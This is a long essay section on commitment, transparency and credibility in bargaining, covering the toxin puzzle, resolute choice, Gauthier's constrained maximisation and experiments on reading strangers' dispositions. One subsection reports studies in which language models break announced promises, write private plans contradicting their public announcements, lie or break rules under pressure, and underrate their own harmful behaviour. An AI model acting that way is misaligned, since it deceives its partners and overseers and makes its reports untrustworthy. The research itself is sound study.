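LessWrong's *Pre-Commitment* distinguishes between *formal* and *effective* precommitment. An agent precommits formally by doing something that others can recognise, such as making a public statement, leaving a deposit or rewriting its own code. Effective precommitment requires no such act, only being, for example, a person who will pay. It rests on the idea that in a deterministic universe, an agent is already committed to whatever it is going to do, and someone who knew enough about it could predict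 this. On that view, a formal precommitment is just easier to predict.

Transparent Newcomb's problem shows what an effective precommitment can achieve. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in a box only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing the money there, will take it and leave another $1,000 behind. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) considers an agent that sees the million and, having made no earlier commitment, decides to act as if it had. With 99 per cent probability, the predictor foresaw this decision and the agent leaves with the million.

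*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) models the hitchhiker as having a disposition that influences both the driver's prediction and the hitchhiker's later choice. The prediction and the choice agree because of this shared influence, without the later choice affecting the earlier prediction.

Effective precommitment is too broad to explain bargaining power by itself. In a deterministic universe, a known coward playing Chicken is effectively precommitted to swerving, and so is a bluffer. A hitchhiker who would certainly pay for a rescue, but whose face doesn't show it, is also effectively precommitted and may still die in the desert. An agent benefits when others can tell what it will do and that behaviour gives them a reason to act as it wants.

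### When transparency exposes empty threats

The main objection to treating transparency as a form of commitment is that it also exposes threats an agent would not carry out. In the earlier example where A demands 5, a proud A would fight if B refused, and an ordinary A would back down. The table shows the results once A has made the demand, depending on how common proud types are and whether B can see which type it faces.

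| | 30% proud, type hidden | 30% proud, type visible | 60% proud, type hidden | 60% proud, type visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proud A** | 40 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| **Ordinary A** | 50 | 50 | 55 | 50 |
| **B, on average** | 47 | 48.5 | 45 | 47 |

When most As are proud, B pays everyone if it cannot tell them apart, so with transparency an ordinary A loses the 5 it would have gained by bluffing. When few are proud, B refuses everyone if it cannot tell them apart, so transparency saves a proud A from a fight. B gains from transparency in both cases. The objection is therefore right about agents whose threats are empty, but an agent that means its threats can gain from transparency here and cannot lose.

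Transparency lets others predict what an agent will do, but it does not make the agent willing to keep a commitment. It does not help a hitchhiker who will not pay, because the driver can see that he will not. It also does not make the other side want what the agent offers. A driver who sees that the hitchhiker will pay may still leave him behind if she has no use for $1,000.

Being predicted accurately gives agents a reason to change their dispositions, and some of those changes are dangerous. Parfit imagines a world in which nobody can deceive anybody and everyone always acts in their own interest. Nobody there could credibly threaten to do something that would hurt both sides. Someone who became a *threat-fulfiller*, a person who always carries out his threats, would have a great advantage. In his example, two people share an island, and one becomes a threat-fulfiller with a bomb that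 could destroy it and forces the other to work for him.

The victim can escape by becoming a *threat-ignorer*, who visibly disregards all threats, because threatening such a person is pointless. This works until the owner of the bomb briefly forgets about the change and threatens him over a coconut. The victim refuses and they both die, even though each had correctly described his disposition to the other.

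Parfit distinguishes promises from threats in this world. If everyone became trustworthy, everyone could gain, because people could make agreements that create new benefits. A threat-fulfiller, however, gains at someone else's expense. If everyone became both a threat-fulfiller and a threat-ignorer, they might all end up worse off than if nobody had, even though each person had a reason to change.

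Kovařík and colleagues also find that being predictable can give a player power over whoever predicts it. In one of their games, the predicted player has an action that is better for it whatever the other player does. Without simulation, it takes that action and gets 1, while the other player gets 2. If the other player always simulates it, the predicted player does better by choosing its other action. The simulator's best response then gives the predicted player 2 and the simulator only 1, so the simulator is worse off than it would be without the ability to simulate.

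In practice, observers often have to make an effort to learn what an agent will do, and Leskelä thinks this favours promises over threats. The driver has a reason to study the hitchhiker's face because she wants to know whether he will pay, whereas the target of a threat has little reason to help verify it. Leskelä makes an exception for simple automatic devices, which others can understand without much cooperation and which suit destructive threats well.

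### Sincerity, reputation and costly signals

Sincerity means saying what one intends or expects. A sincere person can lack commitment ability because nobody believes him. An agent can also have this ability without saying anything, if others can see its plans.

A *reputation* is what others expect of an agent based on its past behaviour. It can help them predict the agent accurately, and it also gives the agent something to lose, so it works partly like a forfeit. Leskelä doubts that it is reliable when the stakes rise over time. Most agents would prefer to be honest while little is at stake, however they mean to behave later, so early honesty is weak evidence of later honesty. A reader commenting on the forum version of her essay, *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, replies that if early honesty were such weak evidence, fewer agents would bother to fake it, which would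 make it stronger evidence. The two effects would balance at some point. Early honesty would then still be some evidence, but the reader gives no reason to think it would be strong.

A *costly signal* is an act that reveals something about an agent because an agent of another type would not find it worth the cost. In the example with the demand for 5, a proud A and an ordinary A would each have 50 if they demanded nothing and 55 if B took them to be proud. A display of resolve that costs each of them 2 is worth making for both, so B learns nothing from it. To be informative, the display must cost a proud A less than 5 and an ordinary A more than 5.

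Parfit sees the same problem for people who really would carry out or ignore threats even when doing so would harm them greatly. They might try to prove it by doing so once when the harm is small. But someone who only wanted the useful reputation would also accept that small harm, so others would still doubt what either would do when the harm was great. Parfit concludes that a real threat-fulfiller should welcome the invention of an infallible lie detector.

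## Whether an agent can know what it will do

The union leader who sincerely expected to hold out for $2 would have passed even an infallible lie detector, so an agent that forecasts its own behaviour for others must be accurate as well as sincere. Its forecast may be wrong because it misjudges itself. In a well-known puzzle, however, an agent knows itself perfectly, and this knowledge prevents it from making a profitable commitment.

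### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who shows someone, here called Clara, a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention. If she does, she will have the money hours before the time to drink, and she can keep it even if she then changes her mind.

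This looks like easy money, but one can argue in steps that Clara will not get it:

1. Clara gets the money only if she intends, at midnight, to drink the toxin.
2. By the afternoon, the money is either in her account or not, and drinking cannot change that. She will have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink.
3. Clara is rational, so she will not drink.
4. She can work this out by midnight, so she expects not to drink.
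5. Nobody can intend to do something that they expect not to do.
6. So Clara cannot form the intention, and the billionaire keeps his money.

In Kavka's version of the fifth step, an intention is a disposition to act based on reasons for the act itself, and Clara has reasons only for having the intention. He compares intentions to beliefs, which people also cannot adopt at will, even if someone pays them to.

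Clara could try to intend now to drink the toxin and then change her mind after midnight. But if that is her plan, she does not intend to drink. Muttering "I will drink that toxin" does not help either. It would help to sign a contract that gives everything she owns to a political party she hates if she does not drink, but the billionaire's terms forbid such binding arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting.

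Clara's self-model is accurate throughout, since she expects to leave the vial alone and would do so. Like Parfit's hitchhiker, she loses because the scanner can detect what she is like. Unlike the driver, however, the billionaire does not care what she does afterwards.

*So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports wide agreement that an ordinary rational person could not form the intention to drink just by deciding to. It names Edward McClennen and David Gauthier as the main dissenters. Both reject the third step of the argument because they think a rational person would drink.

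### Resolute choice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* entry describes problems in which each choice in a series seems to serve a person's concerns but the series as a whole does not. McClennen's answer, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), is *resolute choice*. At the start, a resolute person picks the best plan and then follows it, even when a later step looks unattractive on its own. A *sophisticated* person instead predicts her later choices and considers only the plans she would complete.

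A sophisticated Clara gets nothing, but a resolute Clara prefers a million dollars and a day's illness to neither, and therefore drinks. Because she correctly expects to drink, she can intend to.

The best objection is in Bratman's *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999). By the afternoon, Clara controls only whether she falls ill. Alberts's *Bratman on Intending* summarises the complaint as being that resolute choice stops people from responding when their ranking of the options changes. Bratman thinks people should keep to a plan if they would later regret dropping it. Someone who has resolved to have only one drink the night before an exam will probably be glad the next day that she kept to it. Clara would not regret pouring the toxin away, so on this view she should do so, and the puzzle returns.

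### Gauthier's rational plans

Gauthier (1994) argues in *Assure and Threaten* that a way of deliberating should be judged by everything it makes possible, including the assurances it allows a person to give. On his account, it is rational for a person to keep an assurance if doing so leaves them better off than if they had given none.

Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something he values more highly, then learns that the owner would have taken $50. He should still pay the $100, because he gains from the deal. But if he promised to meet a friend, having forgotten that he needed the time to prepare for an important interview, he may break the promise. Clara should drink, because she ends up better off than if she had never formed the intention to drink.

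Gauthier adds that almost anyone would agree to spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube set to release the toxin in the morning, if this were the only way to get the million. Deciding to drink achieves the same result without the uncomfortable night. His opponents can reply, as Parfit did about the hitchhiker, that a rational decision may still lead to an irrational act.

His rule also prevents some useful promises. In one example, a farmer wants a neighbour's help and would have to help in return. With probability 0.8 the exchange will be worth 8 to him, and otherwise it will be worth 0. Harvesting alone is worth 5. The exchange is worth 6.4 on average, so he would like to promise his help. But if it turns out to be worth 0, he will be worse off than if he had promised nothing, and the rule lets him back out. The neighbour can foresee this, so helping is worth only 8 to her on average.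 Not helping is worth 9, so she does not help.

Parfit (2001) argues in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* against a closely related version of Gauthier's view, on which it is rational to act on a disposition if acquiring it has made one's life go better. In a new version of the island example, becoming a threat-ignorer once saved the victim's life, but rescuers have now landed on the beach, so he would lose almost nothing by handing over the coconut. The past benefit of the disposition still outweighs its future harm, so this view implies that he should refuse and die.

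Gauthier could instead require that the disposition be useful at the time of acting. But trustworthiness is mostly useful while people are negotiating, so under this requirement someone who could break a promise secretly would have no reason to keep it. Clara would have no reason to drink either, because by the afternoon she has already earned the money by intending to drink.

### Choosing whole policies

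Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, on which the hitchhiker pays, gives a reason to doubt the second step of the argument instead. Suppose the scanner detects what Clara's decision procedure will choose in the afternoon. She gets the million and a day's illness if the procedure outputs "drink", and nothing if it outputs "don't drink", so she drinks. She also drinks under *updateless* decision theories, on which an agent chooses a whole policy, specifying what to do after every possible observation. The agent picks the policy that does best on average, as judged before any observation.

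The answer depends on what the scanner detects. If it could detect an intention that Clara's procedure would later overturn, she would do best to have the intention and then not drink the vial. Kavka argues that nobody who foresees the change of mind can have such an intention.

William MacAskill published an objection to functional decision theory in 2019. In his example, an agent must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but a predictor has put a bomb in it if she predicted that the agent would take the right-hand one. She errs once in a trillion trillion times. The agent finds a note in which she explains that she predicted "right" and put the bomb on the left. Functional decision theory still recommends the left-hand box because an agent with that policy almost always saves $100, even though this agent can see the bomb and will die if it follows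 the recommendation.

Defenders can correctly reply that such an agent would almost never be in this position, but that is little help to an agent already in it. Bratman objects to resolute choice on the same grounds. The two sides disagree about whether to judge an act by the policy behind it or by what it can still achieve.

### What each view implies for a failed threat

The theories disagree more sharply about threats, because an agent that makes a threat loses nothing until the threat fails. In the earlier example, A and B hold 50 each, and A threatens to fight unless B pays 5. Fighting leaves A with 40. If A thinks B will pay with probability r, a policy of fighting if refused is worth 55r + 40(1 − r) to A, which is more than the 50 it already holds if r is above two thirds. Suppose A makes the threat, B refuses, and nobody else will ever hear about it.

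On the standard view, A should let the matter drop. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, reports that Kavka and David Lewis thought making a threat and carrying it out need separate justifications. Dworkin himself, and Gauthier in his earlier work, held that if making a threat is justified, so is carrying it out. Resolute choice also implies that A should fight, because the plan was a good one when A adopted it.

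By 1994, Gauthier had changed his mind. B's refusal shows A that making the threat was a mistake, since A would have had 50 without the threat and will have 40 if it fights. A should therefore back down. Because A can foresee this, it cannot sincerely make the threat. A promise is different, because the time to keep it usually comes only after it has worked.

Gauthier makes an exception for a general policy of threatening. Suppose A threatens ten neighbours in this way, nine pay, and the tenth refuses. A has gained 45 from the policy and would lose 10 by fighting, so it would still be 35 better off than if it had never threatened anyone. On Gauthier's account, A must then fight. But his account rules out what he calls apocalyptic threats, where carrying out the threat would lose A more than everything the policy could gain.

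| | One threat, refused | One refusal after nine payments | The same, but fighting costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard view** | back down | back down | back down |
| **Gauthier (1994)** | back down | fight | back down |
| **Resolute choice** | fight if r was above 67% | fight if r was above 67% | fight if r was above 95% |

Policy-level theories agree with resolute choice when B's response depends on A's policy. If B would refuse regardless of A's policy, a policy of fighting gains nothing, and A should not adopt it. These theories make it easier for an agent to threaten sincerely, but the agent must then be willing to fight when fighting no longer achieves anything.

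### Sincere but mistaken

All these arguments assume that the agent predicts itself correctly. If it does not, it can mislead the other side even when it is sincere. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma where B moves second, A gets 2 if both cooperate, −1 if A cooperates and B defects, and 0 if both defect. A does better on average by cooperating if B will keep its promise more than a third of the time.

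Suppose B sincerely believes that it will keep its promise nine times in ten, but would keep it only twice in ten. A trusts B and expects to get 1.7 on average, but gets an average of −0.4. If B makes the opposite mistake, A defects and both get 0, missing an exchange that would have been worth an average of 1.7 to A and 2.1 to B.

With threats, the dangerous mistake is to underestimate one's own resolve. B does better to hand over 5 if A would fight after more than half of refusals. Suppose A honestly puts the chance at 40 per cent, but the true figure is 80 per cent. B refuses, and A usually starts a fight that an accurate forecast would have prevented. If A overestimates its resolve, B hands over the 5, and neither of them finds out that A would have backed down. A has profited from its mistake, so it has little reason to correct it.

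### How well people forecast themselves

Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, asked university students before a charity flower sale whether they would buy a daffodil. 83 per cent said they would, but on average they expected only 56 per cent of their fellow students to buy one. Afterwards, 43 per cent reported having bought one. The students' forecasts were 13 points too high for others and 40 points too high for themselves, which suggests that they had a fair idea of how students behave but did not apply it to themselves.

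Giving to charity is flattering to predict, so the gap may be smaller for more neutral behaviour, but keeping a promise is flattering to predict too. People can also be wrong about why they acted. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Nisbett and Wilson in which participants confidently gave reasons that had not caused their choices.

### How well language models forecast themselves

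Researchers can test language models more thoroughly than they can test people, because they can put the same model in the same situation many times and train a second model as an outside observer. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) did this with models including Llama 70B and GPT-4o. They asked each model about the answer it would give to a hypothetical prompt, such as whether the answer would be an even number or would favour the wealth-seeking option. They trained the model on facts about its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same facts.

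Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time. GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8 per cent of the time, and more training data raised this only to 35.2 per cent. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour more accurately than Llama predicted GPT-4o's. After further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its self-predictions fitted the new behaviour better than the old.

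Before the special training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Even after the training, they could not predict features of longer outputs, such as the main character of a story they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would give in to a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", which is closer to what a bargainer needs to know.

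Later work has disputed what the advantage means. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative explanation, that models are better at predicting similar models and every model is most similar to itself. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a model could succeed by running its usual computation and reporting the result, without monitoring its internal states. Both explanations matter for claims about introspection, but a bargainer only needs the forecast to be right.

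Other tests found no advantage. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) had models write a sentence and then judge their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are. Other models judged it from the prompt and the sentence alone. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models did no better on themselves than on others.

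For threats and promises, it matters more whether an agent can predict how its behaviour would change if the situation changed. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?* by training two small models to say whether a particular edit to a prompt would change their own response. Training improved the predictions, even on new kinds of prompt, but a different model trained on the same data predicted those changes equally well.

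*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It measures how much a model's explanation of its answer helps a second model predict the first model's behaviour in other cases. Models' own explanations helped more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. This suggests that models can reveal something about themselves when they explain a particular answer, but the paper does not test whether they can forecast how often they will keep their word.

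The broadest test so far is *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026). Blandfort and Pawar measured how often twelve models behaved in ways such as giving up a correct answer under pressure, lying or breaking a rule, across nine sets of situations. They then asked each model to predict its own rates and calculated the correlation between prediction and behaviour. When models had only a description of the situation, the correlation was 0.04, which is almost no relation. The table shows the results when models had more information, alongside the main results of Binder and colleagues.

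| What the model had to predict | Itself | An outside observer |
|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues: Llama's short answers | 48.5% correct | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Binder and colleagues: GPT-4o's short answers | 49.4% correct | 36.6% (Llama) |
| Binder and colleagues: whether Llama gives in | 74.5% correct | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |
| Blandfort and Pawar: rates, from past behaviour | correlation 0.19 | 0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4) |
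| Blandfort and Pawar: rates, from the exact test questions | correlation 0.24 | 0.35 (other models' answers about themselves) |

A model's answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its behaviour about as well as its answers about itself, with a correlation of 0.28. The best predictor was the average behaviour of the other models, at 0.53. Frontier models did not do detectably better than small ones, though the data could not exclude a small improvement. The models' estimates of their own harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general, a bias in their own favour like that of the students at the flower sale.

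Blandfort and Pawar suggest that their results differ from Binder's because a model may be able to work out a single short answer internally, but no single computation contains its rate of giving in across many situations. They also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour, so a model partly learned to describe how it had behaved before the training.

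Even if a model can predict what it will do, its promises may be unreliable because it may announce something else. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that nine leading models departed from their announced actions in about 56.6 per cent of scenarios in simple games, and most of the models did so without mentioning that they were breaking a promise. To find out whether models intend to keep their promises when they make them, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had three models write a private plan before making a public announcement. In the games with the most deception, over 90 per cent of the broken announcements already contradicted the private plan, so in these cases the models had correctly predicted their actions but announced different ones.

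In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), by contrast, three models always professed a strong commitment to comply, but under pressure they failed to do so in 2.9 to 6.2 per cent of runs. A partner who knew those failure rates would have predicted the models' behaviour better than one who relied on their statements.

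## Dispositions that others can observe

If others can see an agent's *disposition*, its standing tendency to act in a certain way whether or not this benefits it at the time, they can predict what it will do without relying on its own forecast. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma where B moves second, either a contract with a large enough penalty for defecting or a conscience would make B's promise to cooperate credible. If B's guilt about cheating would outweigh the gain of 1, B will cooperate. If A can see this, A will cooperate too, and each gets 2.

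A conscience has an advantage over a forfeit because no third party can agree to cancel it. But B has no document to show A, so the arrangement works only if A can observe B's conscience in some other way.

### Emotions as commitments

The economist Robert Frank (1987) argued in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* that being known to blush when lying can be a great advantage where people need to trust each other, even though a blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar. He modelled which tastes would help people who need to commit themselves to acts that will later seem unattractive. These tastes differ greatly from the ones economists usually assume.

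Frank developed the idea into a theory of the emotions in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*. Guilt makes promises credible, and anger makes threats credible. In one of his examples, a thief considers stealing a briefcase worth $200. Pressing charges would cost the owner $300 in lost earnings, so a calculating owner would not press charges. An owner who would be too outraged to care about the loss would press charges anyway, and a thief who can see this leaves the briefcase alone. The proud A of the earlier bargaining example benefits from visible pride in the same way.

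The theory requires emotions to have outward signs that are hard to fake. Frank compares them to a toad's croak, which is deeper in larger toads, so a small toad cannot easily pass for a big one. In people, the signs may include facial movements that few can make at will. Capraro and Halpern mention that pupils often widen during deception and that professional poker players look for small signs that reveal an opponent's hand.

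Defectors can gain by imitating a sign that earns trust. Suppose all cooperators have a visible sign that defectors lack. The cooperators deal only with each other and get 2 from each meeting, while the defectors are left to deal with each other and get 0. A defector who imitated the sign would get 3 from every cooperator he met. Imitation would therefore spread until cooperators could no longer use the sign to recognize each other, and cooperators would again do worse than defectors.

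Frank answers that people can look more closely, though this takes effort. Suppose a cooperator gets 2 from dealing with another cooperator and loses 1 to a defector. If a careful check always leads to a real cooperator but reduces the payoff by 0.6, a cooperator who checks gets 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. If a share r of the population cooperates, a cooperator who trusts everyone averages 2r − (1 − r) = 3r − 1, which is more than 1.4 once r is above 0.8. Above that share, cooperators stop checking, so defectors do better and their share grows until checking is worthwhile again. The population therefore tends towards a mixture with about 80 per cent cooperators. On this account, mimics don't refute the theory, but they do mean that nobody can fully trust someone just because they look honest.

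### Gauthier's condition

In *The Incompleat Egoist*, Gauthier (1983) reached a similar idea from rational choice theory. Someone responding only to fixed circumstances, such as the prices in a large market, can do no better than to maximise their own gains. The same policy can be self-defeating when other people respond to the person following it. For example, egoists in a Prisoner's Dilemma get less of what they want than some non-egoists do.

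In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier describes non-egoists who would do better than egoists. They cooperate with people they expect to cooperate and defect against everyone else. He calls them constrained maximisers, but this section uses "cooperators" for them and "defectors" for people who always do whatever benefits them most. He assumes that people are *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their dispositions more accurately than by guessing, but not with certainty.

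Let p be the probability that two cooperators who meet recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the probability that a cooperator who meets a defector mistakes him for a cooperator, so that the defector exploits her. In all other meetings, both sides defect and get 0. With the payoffs of the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, the averages are:

- for a cooperator, 2rp − (1 − r)q, because she gets 2 from a successful meeting with another cooperator and loses 1 when a defector exploits her;
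- for a defector, 3rq, because he gains only when he fools a cooperator.

Cooperators do better when the first amount is larger than the second. Dividing both by 2rq and rearranging gives

p/q > 1.5 + (1 − r)/(2r).

| Share of cooperators (r) | p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| almost everyone | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 6 |

The 1.5 reflects the temptation to defect, since a defector gets 3 from a meeting where a cooperator would get only 2. The other term reflects cooperators' losses to defectors, which matter most when cooperators are rare. Because only the ratio of p to q matters, cooperators who rarely recognise each other can still do better than defectors if defectors fool them even more rarely.

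Gauthier's set-up leaves out meetings in which one cooperator is ready to cooperate and the other mistakes her for a defector. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) adds this accidental exploitation, which makes the condition easier to apply with the payoffs used here. In such a meeting one cooperator loses 1 and the other gains 3, so they get 1 each on average. If each recognises the other independently with probability s, the average payoff from all meetings between cooperators is 2s, and s replaces p in the condition. An experiment can then measure whether people can tell cooperators from defectors well enough.

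Franssen's more serious objection is that the argument may apply only to a single actor who enters a population of people following fixed rules. The condition takes the share of cooperators as given, but if everyone is choosing a disposition at once, that share depends on what they all choose. Suppose p/q is 3. Becoming a cooperator then pays only if more than a quarter of the others do so, so populations of cooperators and populations of defectors could both last. Gauthier's condition thus explains how cooperation can survive among people who are somewhat readable, but not how rational egoists would start cooperating when everyone defects.

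*Gauthier and the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Kuhn 2016) reports that game theorists have also disputed whether the Prisoner's Dilemma is a suitable tool for moral theory. It should be used carefully here because Gauthier's cooperators gain from the effect of their disposition on what others do, so they are playing a larger game in which people first acquire dispositions and then meet. His condition applies to that larger game and doesn't make cooperation the better move in the Prisoner's Dilemma itself. His further claim that acting on a useful disposition is itself rational, which MacIntosh sets out in *Two Gauthiers?*, needs the separate arguments about rational plans.

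### Seeming cooperative without being so

Looking like a cooperator and then defecting would be better still, because this brings 3 instead of 2 each time it works. Gauthier first replies that translucent people cannot choose how they look. A defector who tries to pass for a cooperator will succeed only some of the time, and q already measures how often.

But q is not fixed, because defectors can practise. Gauthier replies that cooperators can practise too, and that they have more to gain from doing so. When everyone gets better at reading others, defectors find potential victims more easily, but those victims also recognise defectors more easily. Cooperators get better at finding each other, and nothing offsets this gain.

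Suppose half the population cooperates, p is 0.6 and q is 0.3. Cooperators and defectors then both average 0.45. If better detection raises p to 0.7 and lowers q to 0.2, cooperators get 0.6 and defectors 0.3. If better disguise instead raises q to 0.4, cooperators get 0.4 and defectors 0.6. Gauthier is right that detection helps cooperators in two ways, but he does not show that it will improve faster than disguise. Defectors have a strong incentive to improve their disguise, and the outcome depends on facts about faces, voices and gossip that cannot be derived from an argument about rationality.

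### Which preferences would spread

Economists have also studied this question in terms of evolution. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) describes the *indirect evolutionary approach*, which Güth and Yaari introduced in 1992. In this approach, people act on their preferences, their actions determine their material success, and preferences that lead to material success become more common. Although only food or money affects how many descendants people have, a concern for fairness, for instance, can spread if it changes how others treat those who have it, as a known hatred of unfair offers does in the Ultimatum Game.

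Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) showed how the result depends on whether people can see each other's preferences. In their model, members of a large population meet at random, and each sees the other's preferences with some probability from zero to one. If everyone can see preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning roughly that no other way of playing would leave people better off on average. If no one can see them, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

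The first result holds because a few newcomers can upset an inefficient population by cooperating among themselves. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) calls this a "secret handshake". Suppose everybody defects, and a few newcomers arrive who cooperate whenever they recognise another newcomer. They defect against the original defectors and get 0, like everyone else. If each sees the other's preferences with probability v, two newcomers who meet get 2v on average, so they do better than the defectors for any v above zero.

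If v is exactly zero, the newcomers cannot find one another, and anyone who cooperates loses 1. So even a slight chance of seeing other people's preferences can make a large difference. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya find that their results otherwise hold up fairly well when preferences are almost always or almost never visible, as long as the outcome involves no randomising. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* extends the theory to games between members of different populations. In one example, an outcome that is stable when no one can see preferences becomes unstable if there is any chance of seeing them. When that chance is small, no outcome without randomising is stable.

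This result differs from Gauthier's condition, under which cooperators who make up a tenth of the population need p to be six times q, because the evolutionary models leave out mimics. An observer in these models sees either the other person's true preferences or nothing, so nobody mistakes a defector for a cooperator. In Gauthier's terms, q is zero, and any share of cooperators is then large enough. The economist Larry Samuelson objected in 2001 that a theory of this kind should explain why preferences are visible instead of assuming that they are. Evolution would presumably also act on people's ability to hide or fake their preferences.

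The preferences that make a group efficient are not always good for the people who have them, either. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* models people who choose whom they deal with, and finds that neither purely selfish people nor people who care only about the total are sure to prevail. Someone who cares only about the total has no objection to a small share of it. When dividing the prize of 100, such a person would avoid a fight but might accept 5, and a partner who could see this would offer no more.

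### When a change of plan may show

An agent can be worse off if others observe its decisions as well as its disposition. In one of Gauthier's examples, Jane wants to go to a party only if Brian stays away, and Brian wants to go only if Jane does. With the values Gauthier gives, Jane should choose at random, going with probability 2/7. This gives her 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Brian's knowing these odds doesn't hurt her, because they make going and staying equally good for him. But if he learns the result before he chooses, he will do whatever she does. The most she can then get is 0.25, by always staying at home.

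In other games, people are better off because others might detect their decisions. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass give the example of two firms that could sue each other in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*. If a firm gains 1 by suing and loses 10 by being sued, any chance above 10 per cent that a leak would provoke a lawsuit in return is enough to deter it. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might both gain from spying on each other.

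A firm only has to believe that its plan might leak, even if no plan ever does. But Halpern and Pass's theory places few limits on such beliefs, so it rules out very few strategies. It rules out a strategy only if its best possible outcome is worse than the worst possible outcome of some other strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating could yield 2 and defecting could yield 0, so a rational player may do either.

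Capraro and Halpern get sharper predictions by describing a player's beliefs with two probabilities. β is how likely the player thinks the partner is to cooperate, and α is how likely the player thinks the partner is to notice a plan to defect and defect in response. Cooperating costs the player c and gives the partner b, so it is worthwhile only if αβb is greater than c. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, b is 3 and c is 1, so a player who is 80 per cent sure of the partner's cooperation should cooperate if α is above about 42 per cent.

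Capraro and Halpern's approach can also explain why people often contribute more to a common pot when the group is larger. Suppose each dollar in the pot returns 40 cents to every member, so a member who keeps a dollar gains 60 cents. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.8, a member of a group of four who keeps the dollar expects to lose about 19 cents because others notice and stop contributing. In a group of eleven, the expected loss is 64 cents, which exceeds the gain, so contributing is the better choice. When firms compete on price, however, experiments find less cooperation in larger groups, and the theory accounts for that too.

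Most of these experiments are anonymous and take place over computers, so other participants could not see a change of plan. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people still expect others to notice, as they would in everyday life. They cite research by Thomas Gilovich and colleagues in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies. Pictures of watching eyes also make people more generous, perhaps by making them feel more visible. If Capraro and Halpern are right, some people keep their promises partly because they overestimate how easily others can read them.

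### How well people read strangers

Frank's and Gauthier's theories require that people can, to some extent, read each other's dispositions. Frank and two psychologists tested this in the best-known experiment on the question (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993). Students talked in groups of three for half an hour, knowing that each would then play a Prisoner's Dilemma with the other two. Anyone who planned to defect therefore had a reason to seem cooperative. Each student then made a choice and predicted what the other two would choose.

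About 74 per cent of the choices were to cooperate, so someone who always predicted cooperation would have been right that often. The students were right about 76 per cent of the time, which is hardly better. Their skill lay in picking out defectors. When they predicted defection, they were right 57 per cent of the time, although only 26 per cent of all choices were defections.

Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar experiments and combined the results with those of the 1993 study and two others, by Jeannette Brosig (2002) and by Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt (2012). They measured accuracy with an *odds ratio*, which divides the odds that people predict cooperation from someone who cooperates by the odds that they predict it from someone who defects. A ratio of 1 means that people are equally likely to predict cooperation in both cases. People cannot raise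 the ratio by always guessing the more common choice.

| Experiment | Conversation | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Brosig | 10 minutes, in pairs | 2.58 (1.67 to 4.00) |
| Sparks and colleagues, first | 25 minutes, groups of 3 or 4 | 0.90 (0.47 to 1.73) |
| Sparks and colleagues, second | 30 minutes, groups of 3 | 2.19 (1.03 to 4.64) |
| Sparks and colleagues, third | 10 to 20 minutes, groups of 2 or 3 | 4.00 (1.69 to 9.50) |
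| All six studies combined | | 2.19 (1.34 to 3.57) |

People can evidently judge strangers' dispositions slightly better than chance in these conditions. The size of the effect is less certain, because the results of the six studies differ by much more than chance would explain. In the first of the new experiments, the students did no better than chance even with people they knew, judging 70 per cent of them correctly when chance would have given 74.5 per cent.

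An odds ratio of 2.19 is also too low to satisfy Gauthier's condition in many cases. At this odds ratio, if people expect cooperation from half of all defectors, they expect it from about 69 per cent of cooperators. The ratio of these rates is less than 1.4, but with the payoffs used here it must exceed 1.5 even when almost everyone cooperates. If people were more suspicious and trusted only 20 per cent of defectors and 35 per cent of cooperators, the ratio would be high enough once about two thirds of the population cooperated. But Sparks and colleagues found that people expected more cooperation than they got.

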